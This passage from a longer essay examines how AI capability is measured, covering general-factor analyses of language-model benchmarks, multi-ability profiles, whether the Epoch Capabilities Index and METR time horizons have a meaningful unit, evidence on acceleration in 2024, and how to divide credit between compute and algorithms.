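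They also found that models tuned to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting text (−0.50). The sample is too small to establish how strong the effect is, but the finding suggests that some training makes a model more useful while making it a worse predictor, which makes it harder to equate intelligence with low loss.

A much larger sample gave a simpler result. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies until 591 were left. Scores on the 12 tests they used were all positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Models' scores on this factor correlated with their number of parameters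 at 0.54, and most of the gain came below about 10 billion parameters.

Ilić and Gignac had planned to fit a general factor above four narrower ones, but that model gave impossible results (negative variances). After seeing the data, they chose a model with a general factor and one extra factor for knowledge and reading. The tests were also rather alike. Three of them were sets of knowledge questions from MMLU that correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99, and none tested spatial ability. They acknowledge that this probably inflated the general factor, and they prefer to call it "artificial general ability" because the models may have acquired achievement rather than intelligence.

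In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto reduced a set of benchmark scores to a few principal components and used these, instead of model size, to predict performance on other tasks. Within a family of similar models, the first component rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. This is the pattern Altman's formula describes, and here it holds for benchmark scores, not just for loss. But different families get different amounts of capability from the same compute, so a forecaster has to know the model family as well as the compute budget.

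The general factor may simply be model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues for this using 4,395 language models and 19 sets of puzzles, such as detecting sarcasm or following objects as people swap them. The average correlation between sets was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that parameter count could predict. Kearns also fitted a statistical model in which size influences several distinct abilities, and it balanced fit and simplicity better than a model without size.

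I think this goes too far in explaining away the general factor. Most of the correlation survived, although parameter count captures only part of the effect of compute, since Chinchilla outperformed the larger Gopher. More importantly, size could be a cause of general ability rather than an alternative explanation for the correlation. If people who trained for more hours were better at running, swimming and cycling, fitness could still be real. But it might not be a single thing, since they could have spent the extra hours practising each sport separately.

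The recent evidence still points to one large factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. (Rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so it doesn't require a benchmark to have equal units.) The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. This small difference is probably the best simple evidence for one dimension, because we would expect a much larger difference if maths and programming ability had little to do with each other.

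But a correlation also depends on which models the researchers include. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. One of its measures covers models from 2019 to 2025, and such a wide range raises correlations. This may also help explain why the general factor is stronger in models than in people. Psychologists mostly compare adults with adults, or children of similar ages. If they tested toddlers and adults together, they would find a much stronger general factor.

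### Has the general factor been shrinking?

Krakauer argues that the general factor grew while developers all scaled up similar models, then weakened as they began to specialise. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the table was empty. Nineteen models had scores on all five of his main tests: MMLU, school maths problems (GSM8K), competition maths problems (MATH), programming (HumanEval) and hard science questions (GPQA Diamond). For these models, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance.

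Later models tend to be better at everything, which explains some of the general factor, but not most of it. To remove this trend, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysed how far each model was above or below the line. The first component then accounted for 77% of the variance, and all ten correlations were still positive, averaging 0.71. A model that was unusually good at maths for its date was usually also good at programming for its date.

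He then split the models into periods.

| Period | Four tests (without GPQA Diamond) | All five tests |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8 models) | 92% (7 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 80% (7 models) | 77% (7 models) |
| From September 2024 | 64% (4 models) | not given |

The 64% figure is compatible with a strong general factor, a weak one or none. In his own parallel analysis, Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models on four tests, so that any relation between the tests was accidental. The first component's share still exceeded 64% about one time in twenty. With only four models, chance would produce shares that high more often.

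Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis isn't possible for this period, and that the second factor he sees in it is only suggestive. The factor's reported size also can't be right. Four standardised tests have a total variance of 4. If the first component accounts for 64% of this, or 2.56, only 1.44 is left for all the others, but the paper gives 1.88 for the second component alone. Krakauer seems to have divided by the wrong number, and the correct value would be about 1.41. Parallel analysis never supported a second factor in the periods and combinations of tests where it was possible.

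The fall from 92% to 77% on five tests is harder to dismiss because it is based on seven models in each period. Krakauer attributes it to real differences between models, arguing that there is almost no time trend within a six-month period. But the first period lasted thirteen months, and scores on competition maths rose by about 34 percentage points a year over the whole sample, so some of the 92% may come from the time trend.

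The whole fall could also occur if the models differed less in general ability. Suppose a model's score on each test is its general ability plus independent noise with a variance of 1. If general ability has a variance of V across the models, any two tests correlate at V/(V + 1). When V is 9, the correlations are 0.9 and the first component accounts for 92% of the variance on five tests. When V is 2.5, the correlations are about 0.71 and the share is 77%. So a fall of about half in the standard deviation of general ability, from 3 to 1.6, would reproduce Krakauer's result without any model having become more specialised. On the four tests, a fall in the standard deviation to a little over a third of its original value would take the share from 92% to 64%.

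The spread may well have narrowed. The first period includes both Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 models, and GPT-4, which is more than halfway up Krakauer's scale from the weakest to the strongest. By the second period, the average score on the five tests had risen from 59% to 80%, which left less room for good models to pull ahead. We could check by comparing the unstandardised variances from the two periods. Specialisation should have increased the differences that the general factor doesn't explain, whereas a narrower spread alone should have left those about the same and reduced the differences it does explain. The general factor's percentage share can fall in either case, so Krakauer's percentages can't distinguish the two.

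Krakauer also argues for specialisation from the correlations left after removing the first component. Seven of the ten are negative, and he concludes that getting better at one thing comes at the expense of another. But removing the first component automatically makes many of these correlations negative. In the invented table, for example, model A is on average 1.67 steps below the mean. It scores above its own average in programming, so it has to score below it on some other test, because the differences from that average add up to zero. For five equally correlated tests, the average leftover correlation has to be −0.25, and Krakauer reports −0.24.

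The two hardest tests, competition maths and science questions, are still correlated (0.59), and so are school maths and programming (0.53). This gives some support to the idea of two narrower abilities below the general one, but it doesn't show that developers have to sacrifice one to improve the other.

### One deep ability or many paid-for ones

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written around the release of Google's Gemini 3 in late 2025, describes a similar analysis of the data behind the ECI. The first component accounted for about half the variance and had positive weights on all the main benchmarks. Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled them in based on similar models. This may have made the models look more alike than they were.

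The second component was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. Models scored highly on it if they were good at long tasks on a computer but relatively bad at very hard maths and at understanding images and video. It was named "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the bottom five were all OpenAI models. Later models may not show this pattern, but it fits what people generally believed about Anthropic's priorities, which makes it a little more credible than the statistics alone would.

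Epoch AI offers two explanations for the much larger first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well models do on tasks that seem unrelated, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, many unrelated abilities each take separate work to improve, and developers pay to improve all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

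The deep world and the contingent world can produce the same scores. Imagine three developers who spend $1 million, $2 million and $4 million. In the deep world, the money buys general ability. In the contingent world, each developer spends half on maths and half on programming, and work on one doesn't improve the other. In both worlds, the developer who spends most does best at both subjects, and the maths and programming scores are perfectly correlated. More benchmarks or better statistics wouldn't distinguish the two worlds as long as every developer splits the money equally.

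If a developer moves money from maths to programming, its models get worse at maths in the contingent world but not in the deep one. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent world because Anthropic concentrated on programming and computer tasks, and its models didn't turn out to be exceptional at advanced maths. The evidence is weak because a company could also produce a small second component by adding finishing touches to a deep general ability.

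Developers' spending on specialised training data, such as simulated tasks from particular industries, may be stronger evidence. If practice at programming improved everything else, it would be less obvious why they need simulated accounting tasks. But this spending isn't conclusive either. A developer might buy many kinds of practice because variety produces general ability, or because general ability is not quite enough for specialised work.

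Training an AI system in one skill sometimes improves others and sometimes doesn't. AlphaGo could only play Go, so work on it didn't improve machine translation. Early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and soon overtook specialised programs at many language tasks. Training in one skill could also help some others a lot and the rest hardly at all.

Epoch AI suggests testing this with a benchmark that measures something unusual that models haven't seen, and checking whether scores on it follow the general component. They should in the deep world but not in the contingent world, where nobody has paid for that ability. But outsiders don't know what counts as unusual, since developers seldom disclose what a model was trained on. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also get more attention than those on which they do as expected, which creates a selection effect.

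Haznitrama and colleagues ran a similar test with a different aim. They gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. The tasks were to identify the missing pattern in a grid, find hidden tokens without reopening empty boxes, and sort cards by an unstated rule that changes without warning. A model's average on these tests correlated at 0.86 with its average on standard benchmarks, which favours the deep world. But when the grids were images, the correlation with the standard average was only 0.09.

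With about ten models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.57 to 0.68 for the correlation of 0.09 and from 0.50 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.86, so the contrast could be partly luck. The models also did worse on images in general, so the grid test may have measured the ability to read images more than reasoning. The tests are also not very unusual, since the grid test dates from 1938 and people have written a great deal about it.

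An experiment during training would be more convincing. A developer could take three identical copies of a model and give the first extra practice at maths, the second extra practice at programming, and the third the same amount of ordinary text. It could then test all three on many subjects, including some that none had practised. In the deep world, any practice that raised general ability would improve results in every subject. In the contingent world, each copy would improve only at what it had practised. Under mutualism, the result would be somewhere in between. The result might also depend on the model's size and how much it had already learned, so one experiment wouldn't settle the question for every future model.

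Whichever world we are in, developers may be able to keep raising all the scores. Epoch AI doubts that there is any limit in principle to how many tasks they can cover with training data. But in the contingent world, training on some tasks does little to improve others, so broad improvement lasts only as long as revenue and investment pay for it.

### Profiles instead of a single score

If one number leaves something out, researchers can use several. More numbers always fit old results at least as well, because the added flexibility lets a model fit noise too, so a better test is how well they predict results that the researchers held back.

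*AI Cartography* uses results from more than 4,000 models to compare six ways of organising abilities by how well each predicts which held-back questions a model gets right. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. One general factor scored 0.90, and adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised this to 0.95. A more flexible structure, which had no general factor but let the benchmark abilities all correlate with each other, scored only 0.73. A single number therefore provided most of the predictive accuracy, benchmark-specific factors added some, and too much flexibility made the predictions worse. The paper tested these predictions on new questions from familiar benchmarks, not on new kinds of task.

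The case for several numbers is stronger when we include people as well as models. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, but close to chance on GPQA's science questions. Many models do well on GPQA and poorly on ARC-AGI. The ECI gives each model one ability and each benchmark one difficulty, so one of these benchmarks has to count as harder for everyone, and neither choice fits both the people and the models.

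An extension of the ECI from late summer 2026 deals with this by giving each test-taker four abilities. The test-takers include nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a weight for each ability. A test-taker scores well when its weighted abilities together exceed the difficulty, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Judging by the benchmarks that define them, the four abilities are something like solving unfamiliar visual puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, carrying out long tasks, and answering older kinds of exam question.

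On this analysis, the best models had passed all the human groups in scientific knowledge and reasoning. In puzzles they had probably passed average people but not experts, and in long tasks they were just reaching the level of skilled generalists. The question of whether AI is above or below human level therefore had at least three answers. The science result is less impressive than it sounds, because skilled people without the relevant training scored 22% on the hardest GPQA questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. This suggests that the benchmark measures knowledge of science more than the ability to do it.

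The four-ability version predicted held-back scores much better than a one-ability version, by a margin about thirty times its estimated uncertainty. But part of this gain probably comes from having people and AI models in the same table, where a single ability was bound to fail. The gain doesn't measure how much better four numbers are than one for comparing AI models with each other.

It was also hard to determine what the four abilities were. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, or about six per test-taker, which isn't much for estimating four abilities. Without extra assumptions, different runs of the analysis produced different abilities. The researchers got a stable set by assuming that experts are at least as good as average people at everything, and that new models tend to be better than their predecessors. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.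 A profile used in place of a single score therefore depends partly on such assumptions.

ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, starts with what tasks require instead of with models' scores. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote descriptions of 18 kinds of demand, such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular subjects, and used a language model to rate how much of each a question requires. A legal puzzle might require a lot of reasoning and legal knowledge but no chemistry. They then built a profile of each of 15 models by recording how its success fell as each demand rose. Because the scales describe questions, anyone can rate a new task and compare it with a model's profile before testing the model on it.

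This avoids some of the problems with factor analysis. The meaning of a demand doesn't change when a new model joins the sample, and an ability doesn't disappear because the sampled models vary little. But the researchers chose the 18 scales, and the ratings may miss whatever makes a task hard for a machine, so a model can fail a question that looks trivial to the rater. Zhou and colleagues found that the demands predicted success better than methods that learn directly from the text of the questions, especially for new tasks and benchmarks. That result doesn't show that the demands predict better than a single capability score combined with a good estimate of each question's difficulty.

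Kearns estimated AI models' abilities after leaving out whole sets of puzzles, then predicted how the models would do on those sets. The average error was 1.16 using several abilities, 1.47 using principal components and 3.56 using model size alone. The abilities predicted better than principal components on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference between their average errors could easily be due to chance. A model's results on other tests are evidently much more useful for prediction than its size. It is less clear that dividing those results into named abilities improves prediction much.

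A fairer comparison would record the predictions before a new benchmark appears. One forecaster would use only each model's overall score, another would use its profile, and both would get the same information about the new tasks. If the profile predicted better only on benchmarks like the old ones, its extra numbers would mainly reflect the old tests. If it also predicted better on unfamiliar tasks, buyers and forecasters would have a practical reason to use it, even if one general factor still accounted for three quarters of the variance.

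## Whether capability has a unit of measurement

A single number could rank every AI model correctly without showing how far apart the models are, which forecasters need to know. On the two measures forecasters use most, the best models' ECI scores have risen roughly linearly, while their time horizons have grown exponentially. Lewis argued in August 2026 that both trends describe the same progress on different scales, and that neither scale shows how much capability itself has improved.

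### How the ECI turns scores into distances

New benchmarks are too hard for old models and old ones are too easy for new models, so many models have no useful test in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe how the ECI compares them anyway. The method assumes that

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

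On a benchmark with a slope of 1, model A scores 27% and model B scores 88%. Model A is 1 unit below the benchmark's difficulty, because σ(−1) is about 0.27, and model B is 2 units above it, because σ(2) is about 0.88. The two models are therefore 3 units apart. If model B scores only 27% on a harder benchmark, also with a slope of 1, and model C scores 88% on it, then C is 3 units above B and 6 above A, although A and C never took the same test.

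Nobody knows the slopes and difficulties beforehand, so a computer has to estimate them together with the capabilities. Ho and colleagues looked for the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because those models did little to help compare one benchmark with another.

The scores don't determine a zero or a unit for capability. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, and doubling them all while halving every slope leaves α(C − D) unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet have 1.81 and 1.97, so GPT-5's number is 46% or 35% higher. Epoch AI publishes the index on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and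 GPT-5 has 150, which makes GPT-5's number 15% higher. These percentages depend on the choice of scale, so none of them measures how much more capable GPT-5 is, and "twice as capable" has no meaning on the index.

The ratio between two gaps stays the same whatever zero and unit we choose. GPT-4 has 1.60 on the first scale and o1-mini has 2.16, so the step from GPT-4 to o1-mini is about half the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If the equation is right, the ECI is therefore an interval scale like Celsius, and it is meaningful to say that progress has sped up.

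### The same scores on three curves

The sizes of the gaps depend on the choice of an S-shaped (logistic) curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100%. It fitted about equally well, explaining 86.8% of the variance in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve.

The table shows what the choice does to five invented models released a year apart, which score 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on one benchmark. Each column counts the first year's gain as 1. The last column uses the Gompertz curve, an S-shaped curve that rises quickly from 0% and levels off slowly towards 100%. (Ho and colleagues didn't test that one, and it is here only for illustration.)

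| Rise in score | Gain on logistic curve | Gain on straight line | Gain on Gompertz curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% to 73% | 1 | 1 | 1.24 |
| 73% to 88% | 1 | 0.65 | 1.41 |
| 88% to 95% | 1 | 0.31 | 1.50 |

Progress is steady on the first curve, slows down on the second and speeds up on the third.

This matters less for the ECI than the table suggests, because a model near the top of one benchmark is usually nearer the middle of another. Lewis accepts that any sensible curve would give broadly similar results. ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so the choice of curve can make little difference.

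He worries more about the assumption that every benchmark has the same curve once we shift or stretch it. Suppose AI progress is slowing, but each new benchmark covers a narrower range of ability than the last. Models' scores would rise quickly on each one, so progress could look steady. The equation can correct for this by giving the new benchmarks steeper slopes, but only if it has the right shape for each curve. According to Lewis, real benchmarks are only roughly S-shaped, and to varying degrees. Without a shared shape, the scores determine only the order of the models, not the distances between them.

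Benchmark designers make this problem worse because they need tests that distinguish among today's best models and among the next few. The tests therefore change along with the models, which makes it hard to tell whether a change in the trend comes from the tests or the models.

### Michell's complaint about psychometrics

Psychologists have long had this argument about people. According to Lewis, Joel Michell objects that psychometrics, the science of mental measurement, takes for granted that traits such as intelligence come in amounts and builds this assumption into its models.

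In the classical method of scoring IQ, testers rank people by their total scores and then fit the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 because the testers defined it that way. A similar problem arises when testers link tests for different ages to track children's progress through school. Some methods make the progress appear to speed up and others make it appear to stall, and there is little evidence to show which is right.

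Michell also points out that, oddly, the kind of model the ECI uses can measure distances between abilities only because people and AI models are unreliable near their limits. If every question had a sharp threshold, so that anyone above it always answered correctly and anyone below it always failed, someone who passed the ten easiest questions would be better than someone who passed nine, but we couldn't tell by how much. Lewis isn't sure this is a fair objection, since a gradual rise in success gives more information than a sharp threshold does.

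Testers could get a firmer unit by using only questions with the same slope. One unit of ability would then change the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question. Odds also have a true zero, so "twice the odds" makes sense. The pupil who gets 6 out of 10 in maths has odds of 3 to 2, and the one who gets 4 has 2 to 3, so the first has 2.25 times the odds of the second. Such a test gives a good unit for answering questions, but we would still have to find out how that relates to the ability we care about.

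### Hours as a unit

Hours look like a way out of all this, since everyone understands them and four hours really is twice two hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains how the calculation works. There are about 230 tasks, and skilled people attempt most of them against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, or a researcher's estimate if nobody has a successful time. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits the curve

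p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. h and β are numbers that METR estimates for each model. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the model completes one-hour tasks 80% of the time. If β is 0.5, it manages 80% only on 15-minute tasks.

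This is the same equation as the ECI's, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. The main difference is that METR gets most of its difficulties by timing people on the tasks, whereas the ECI infers them from the models' scores.

Because the equation uses logarithms, steady growth in test score becomes exponential growth in time horizon. If a test had equal numbers of tasks lasting 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes and so on, a model would complete one more group of tasks each time its horizon doubled, and its score would rise by the same amount. Lewis finds that the real tasks behave much like this, with each doubling adding about 6 percentage points. A line of models that gained 12 points a year would therefore quadruple its horizon each year, from one hour to four hours to 16 hours.

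The same conversion connects hours with the ECI. Ho and colleagues found that they could predict a model's time horizon fairly well from its capability C:

horizon in minutes = e<sup>3.69C − 4.58</sup>

For GPT-5 this gives a horizon of about three hours, while METR measured about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Each extra unit of C multiplies the horizon by about 40, so progress that looks linear when we plot C looks exponential when we plot the hours.

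Lewis treats the exponential as more than a result of how the testers spaced their tasks, since the human times were measured and the models might have followed some other pattern. He suggests that it is mainly a fact about people, who need exponentially more time as a task gets harder for them. He could recall an answer from the multiplication table much faster than a child could work it out, but he might need weeks with the textbooks for an exam question that a doctoral student in maths can do quickly. We would hardly say that the student is hundreds of times better at maths. If each equal gain in human ability cuts the time a task takes by a constant factor, each equal gain in AI ability could lengthen the horizon by a constant factor too.

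A task's length therefore also depends on who is timed doing it. According to Lewis, METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as hired testers on tasks that came from maintaining METR's code. If different people were timed, every horizon could be several times longer or shorter. This wouldn't affect the growth rate much as long as the factor was about the same for short and long tasks.

Lewis admits that one could reverse his explanation. Our eyes and ears respond roughly to the logarithm of the intensity of light and sound, and our impressions of ability may be compressed in the same way. If so, the doctoral student may really be hundreds of times better at maths, but we would have to say the same about children growing up, and an AI system could be 100 times better than an expert and still be far from the limit of human ability.

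### One new version against all earlier progress

If hours measured capability, some of the consequences would be strange. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719 minutes, an increase of 426. Lewis points out that, by this measure, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was a greater advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

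The result is much more sensible on a logarithmic scale. Opus 4.6's horizon is about 1.3 doublings above Opus 4.5's, which is about 8.2 doublings above one minute.

Lewis concedes that this example may be unfair. Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, its horizon is very uncertain, and on the 80% horizon the step was only about 40% as large as all the progress before it. But steady doubling always produces similarly large steps. In the series 1, 2, 4, 8, the last step, from 4 to 8, is as large as everything up to 4. On both the 50% and the 80% horizon, the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was larger than all the progress up to Opus 4.1.

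The figure of 719 minutes also depends heavily on results on very short tasks. METR calculated that if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, even though the model would have been strictly better. This happens because the fitted curve has a single slope for all tasks. Failures at a few very easy tasks flatten the curve, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. With a 9-hour horizon for Opus 4.6, the step from Opus 4.5 would be 247 minutes, slightly less than all the earlier gains combined.

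Excluding publicly available tasks lowers the figure for Opus 4.6 to about 7 hours. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on these tasks. The drop came mostly from a handful of optimisation tasks, at which Opus 4.6 seems to be genuinely good, so a few tasks can change the result substantially. The human times are also noisy, with only about 80% of individual attempts falling within a factor of three of a task's estimated true length. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) therefore says it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

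The problem is worst for the strongest models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, of which only 31 take eight hours or longer and none takes more than 30 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with the notice "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". Above that level, even someone who accepts hours as the unit can't use them to say that one model is twice as good as another.

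These uncertainties affect single values more than the long trend. *How to game the METR plot* objects that the best models in 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, but only 14 tasks fell in that range. One reader replied that the case for exponential growth also draws on the previous six years and on similar trends in other data. This is a good defense of the claim that horizons measured in hours are growing exponentially, but it doesn't show that hours are the right unit for capability.

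### Whether progress sped up in 2024

When a time horizon doubles at a steady rate, each doubling adds more hours than the last, so the usual test for acceleration is whether the logarithm of the horizon started to rise faster. It seems to have done so in 2024, and the growth of the ECI sped up in a similar way. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. They compare this with a possible fall in the doubling time of horizons from about seven months to four, which would make growth 1.75 times as fast.

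The ECI result is weak evidence on its own. It fell just short of the doubling in speed that Ho and colleagues had set as their threshold for detecting an acceleration. In simulated histories where progress never sped up, their method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is more convincing. It fitted eight kinds of trend to four measures and compared how well each trend predicted later results, up to six months ahead. For the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of maths benchmarks, the best overall choice was one straight line for reasoning models, which write out a long working before they answer, and another for the rest. The reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. A single straight line predicted best for the fourth measure, which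 came from WeirdML, a programming benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI also repeated the analysis with daily values, so that companies couldn't create an apparent acceleration by releasing models more often.

Lewis suspects that the measures share a distortion. Around the time reasoning models arrived, researchers published many new benchmarks in maths, programming and multi-step reasoning, which these models are good at. In his analysis of the ECI's data, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. The index may now measure something slightly different, closer to the strengths of the new models.

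He thinks the time horizon has a similar join, because its tasks combine a set of very short software actions with much longer jobs. A long job is roughly a chain of short actions, so, as with the 20-step job described earlier, a small gain in reliability on each action produces a much larger one on the whole job. Once models had mastered the short tasks, their total scores would rise faster even if their underlying ability grew at the same rate as before. The bend comes at a score of about 25%, roughly where the short tasks run out.

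WeirdML fits both explanations. Lewis would expect no bend there, because it is one benchmark with a fairly shallow slope. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't trained reasoning models for WeirdML's restricted conditions. The benchmark also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change could easily have failed to show up.

Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. We would see the same data if AI had really accelerated, the new benchmarks happened to be steeper, and the equation had corrected for this properly. He also chose the 2024 dividing line himself and had to look up some of the benchmarks' release dates. He didn't try recalculating the index from only the earlier or only the later benchmarks. He thinks that even if the bend disappeared, this would prove little, because so much less data would remain.

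Some acceleration in maths and programming is probably real, because Epoch AI's result held up under several ways of treating the data and coincided with a large change in how developers train models. A general doubling in the speed of AI progress is much less certain. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that show a bend focus on programming and maths, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models by trial and error. A good test would give models from before and after 2024 the same set of tasks in many fields, ranging from very easy to very hard, with similar slopes throughout. If the bend still appeared, steeper new benchmarks couldn't explain it.

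### What a useful scale would need

Epoch AI defends the ECI as a linear scale. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, although other things we care about may not be linear in the index.

People's impressions only partly support this. In an early version of the index, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many people had found the earlier jump more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that people had got used to the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or that there was too little data on the oldest models. Lewis replies that the distances come from the equation, so there was little reason to expect them to match people's impressions.

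A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argues that if AI progress is linear, the ECI is more likely to show it than the logarithm of the time horizon, because the ECI uses more data of more kinds. More varied data should certainly improve the ranking, but it doesn't determine the size of the steps between ranks.

A better argument is that the index makes several relationships simple. Capability on this scale rises roughly linearly with time, the logarithm of training compute, and the logarithm of the time horizon, even though Ho and colleagues gave their method no information about any of these. This is a good reason to reject silly scales, such as Lewis's example of the ECI raised to the power of 250. But if we used e<sup>C</sup> instead of C, the relationships would still be simple, with capability growing exponentially over time and as a power of compute. Simplicity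 therefore doesn't settle whether progress is linear or exponential, which is the choice that matters most to forecasters.

Effective compute avoids the difficulty by measuring inputs. If a new training method needs a tenth of the compute to match an older model's performance, it is ten times as efficient. This holds on any scale of capability, because it requires only that the two models perform equally well. Effective compute also has a true zero, so "twice as much" has a clear meaning. But a model with ten times the effective compute isn't necessarily ten times as capable.

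The most hopeful comparison is with temperature, and Lewis draws here on *Inventing Temperature* by the historian of science Hasok Chang. Mercury and alcohol both expand as they get warmer, but not in quite the same way. If we mark a mercury thermometer and an alcohol one at the same two fixed points and divide the space between into equal degrees, they will disagree slightly in the middle, and we can't tell from the liquids alone which is right. Liquid thermometers also have floors and ceilings, as benchmarks do, because mercury freezes and alcohol boils.

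Scientists solved this problem by improving their instruments and theories together over a long time. Thermodynamics eventually gave them a definition of temperature that didn't depend on any particular liquid. In theory, the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work is 1 − T<sub>cold</sub>/T<sub>hot</sub>, with both temperatures in kelvins. Between 300 and 600 kelvins this is 50%, so "twice as hot" corresponds to a definite limit on what an engine can do. But as a reader of Lewis's post observes, one degree near absolute zero matters far more to someone building a quantum computer than one degree at room temperature. Similarly, a good unit of capability wouldn't measure how much each step matters.

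This history partly answers Michell, since people used degrees long before they had a theory to justify them. AI researchers also have some advantages over psychologists, because they can give a model the same test thousands of times without tiring it, reset it afterwards, and remove parts of it to see what happens. The scaling laws are unusually regular, and Lewis wonders whether effective compute might eventually lead to something like the theory of heat engines, though he doesn't expect this soon. Different thermometers nearly agreed from the start, whereas the ECI and the time horizon differ as much as a straight line and an exponential curve. AI researchers also have very few fixed points comparable to the freezing point of water against which to check a new test.

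Some comparisons don't need a unit. On any scale that ranks GPT-4 below o1 and o1 below GPT-5, the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is larger than the improvement from o1 to GPT-5, because the first includes the second. The length of a delay also doesn't depend on the scale. If one company's model reaches in June the level that another's reached the previous December, it is six months behind. But to say whether the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was larger than the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5, we have to choose a scale, because neither improvement includes the other.

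## What compute and money have bought

Every year, developers have spent more on AI and AI systems have become more capable. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Financial Times figures that Tom's Hardware reported. Not all of that spending is for AI. The best ECI score has risen by 14 or 15 points a year, depending on which of Epoch AI's counts one uses. It went from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

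These figures appear to fit Altman's formula, because compute grows by a roughly constant factor each year while the score rises by a roughly constant number of points. A fivefold increase is about 0.7 of a tenfold one on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase in compute went with a rise of roughly 20 points.

This would be the price of 20 points only if nothing else had changed, but developers also found better algorithms, collected better data and hired more researchers in the same years. Because these changes happened together, we can't tell from the scores alone how much each one contributed.

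### Dividing the credit

Effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute, offers one way to divide the credit. Its logarithm is a sum:

log effective compute = log training compute + log algorithmic efficiency

If compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency grows 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold. Compute's share of the growth is then log 5 / log 15, or about 59%. The table gives the share for other rates.

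| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Compute's share if compute grows 5x a year | Compute's share if compute grows 1.55x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 59% | 29% |
| 6x | 47% | 20% |
| 50x | 29% | 10% |

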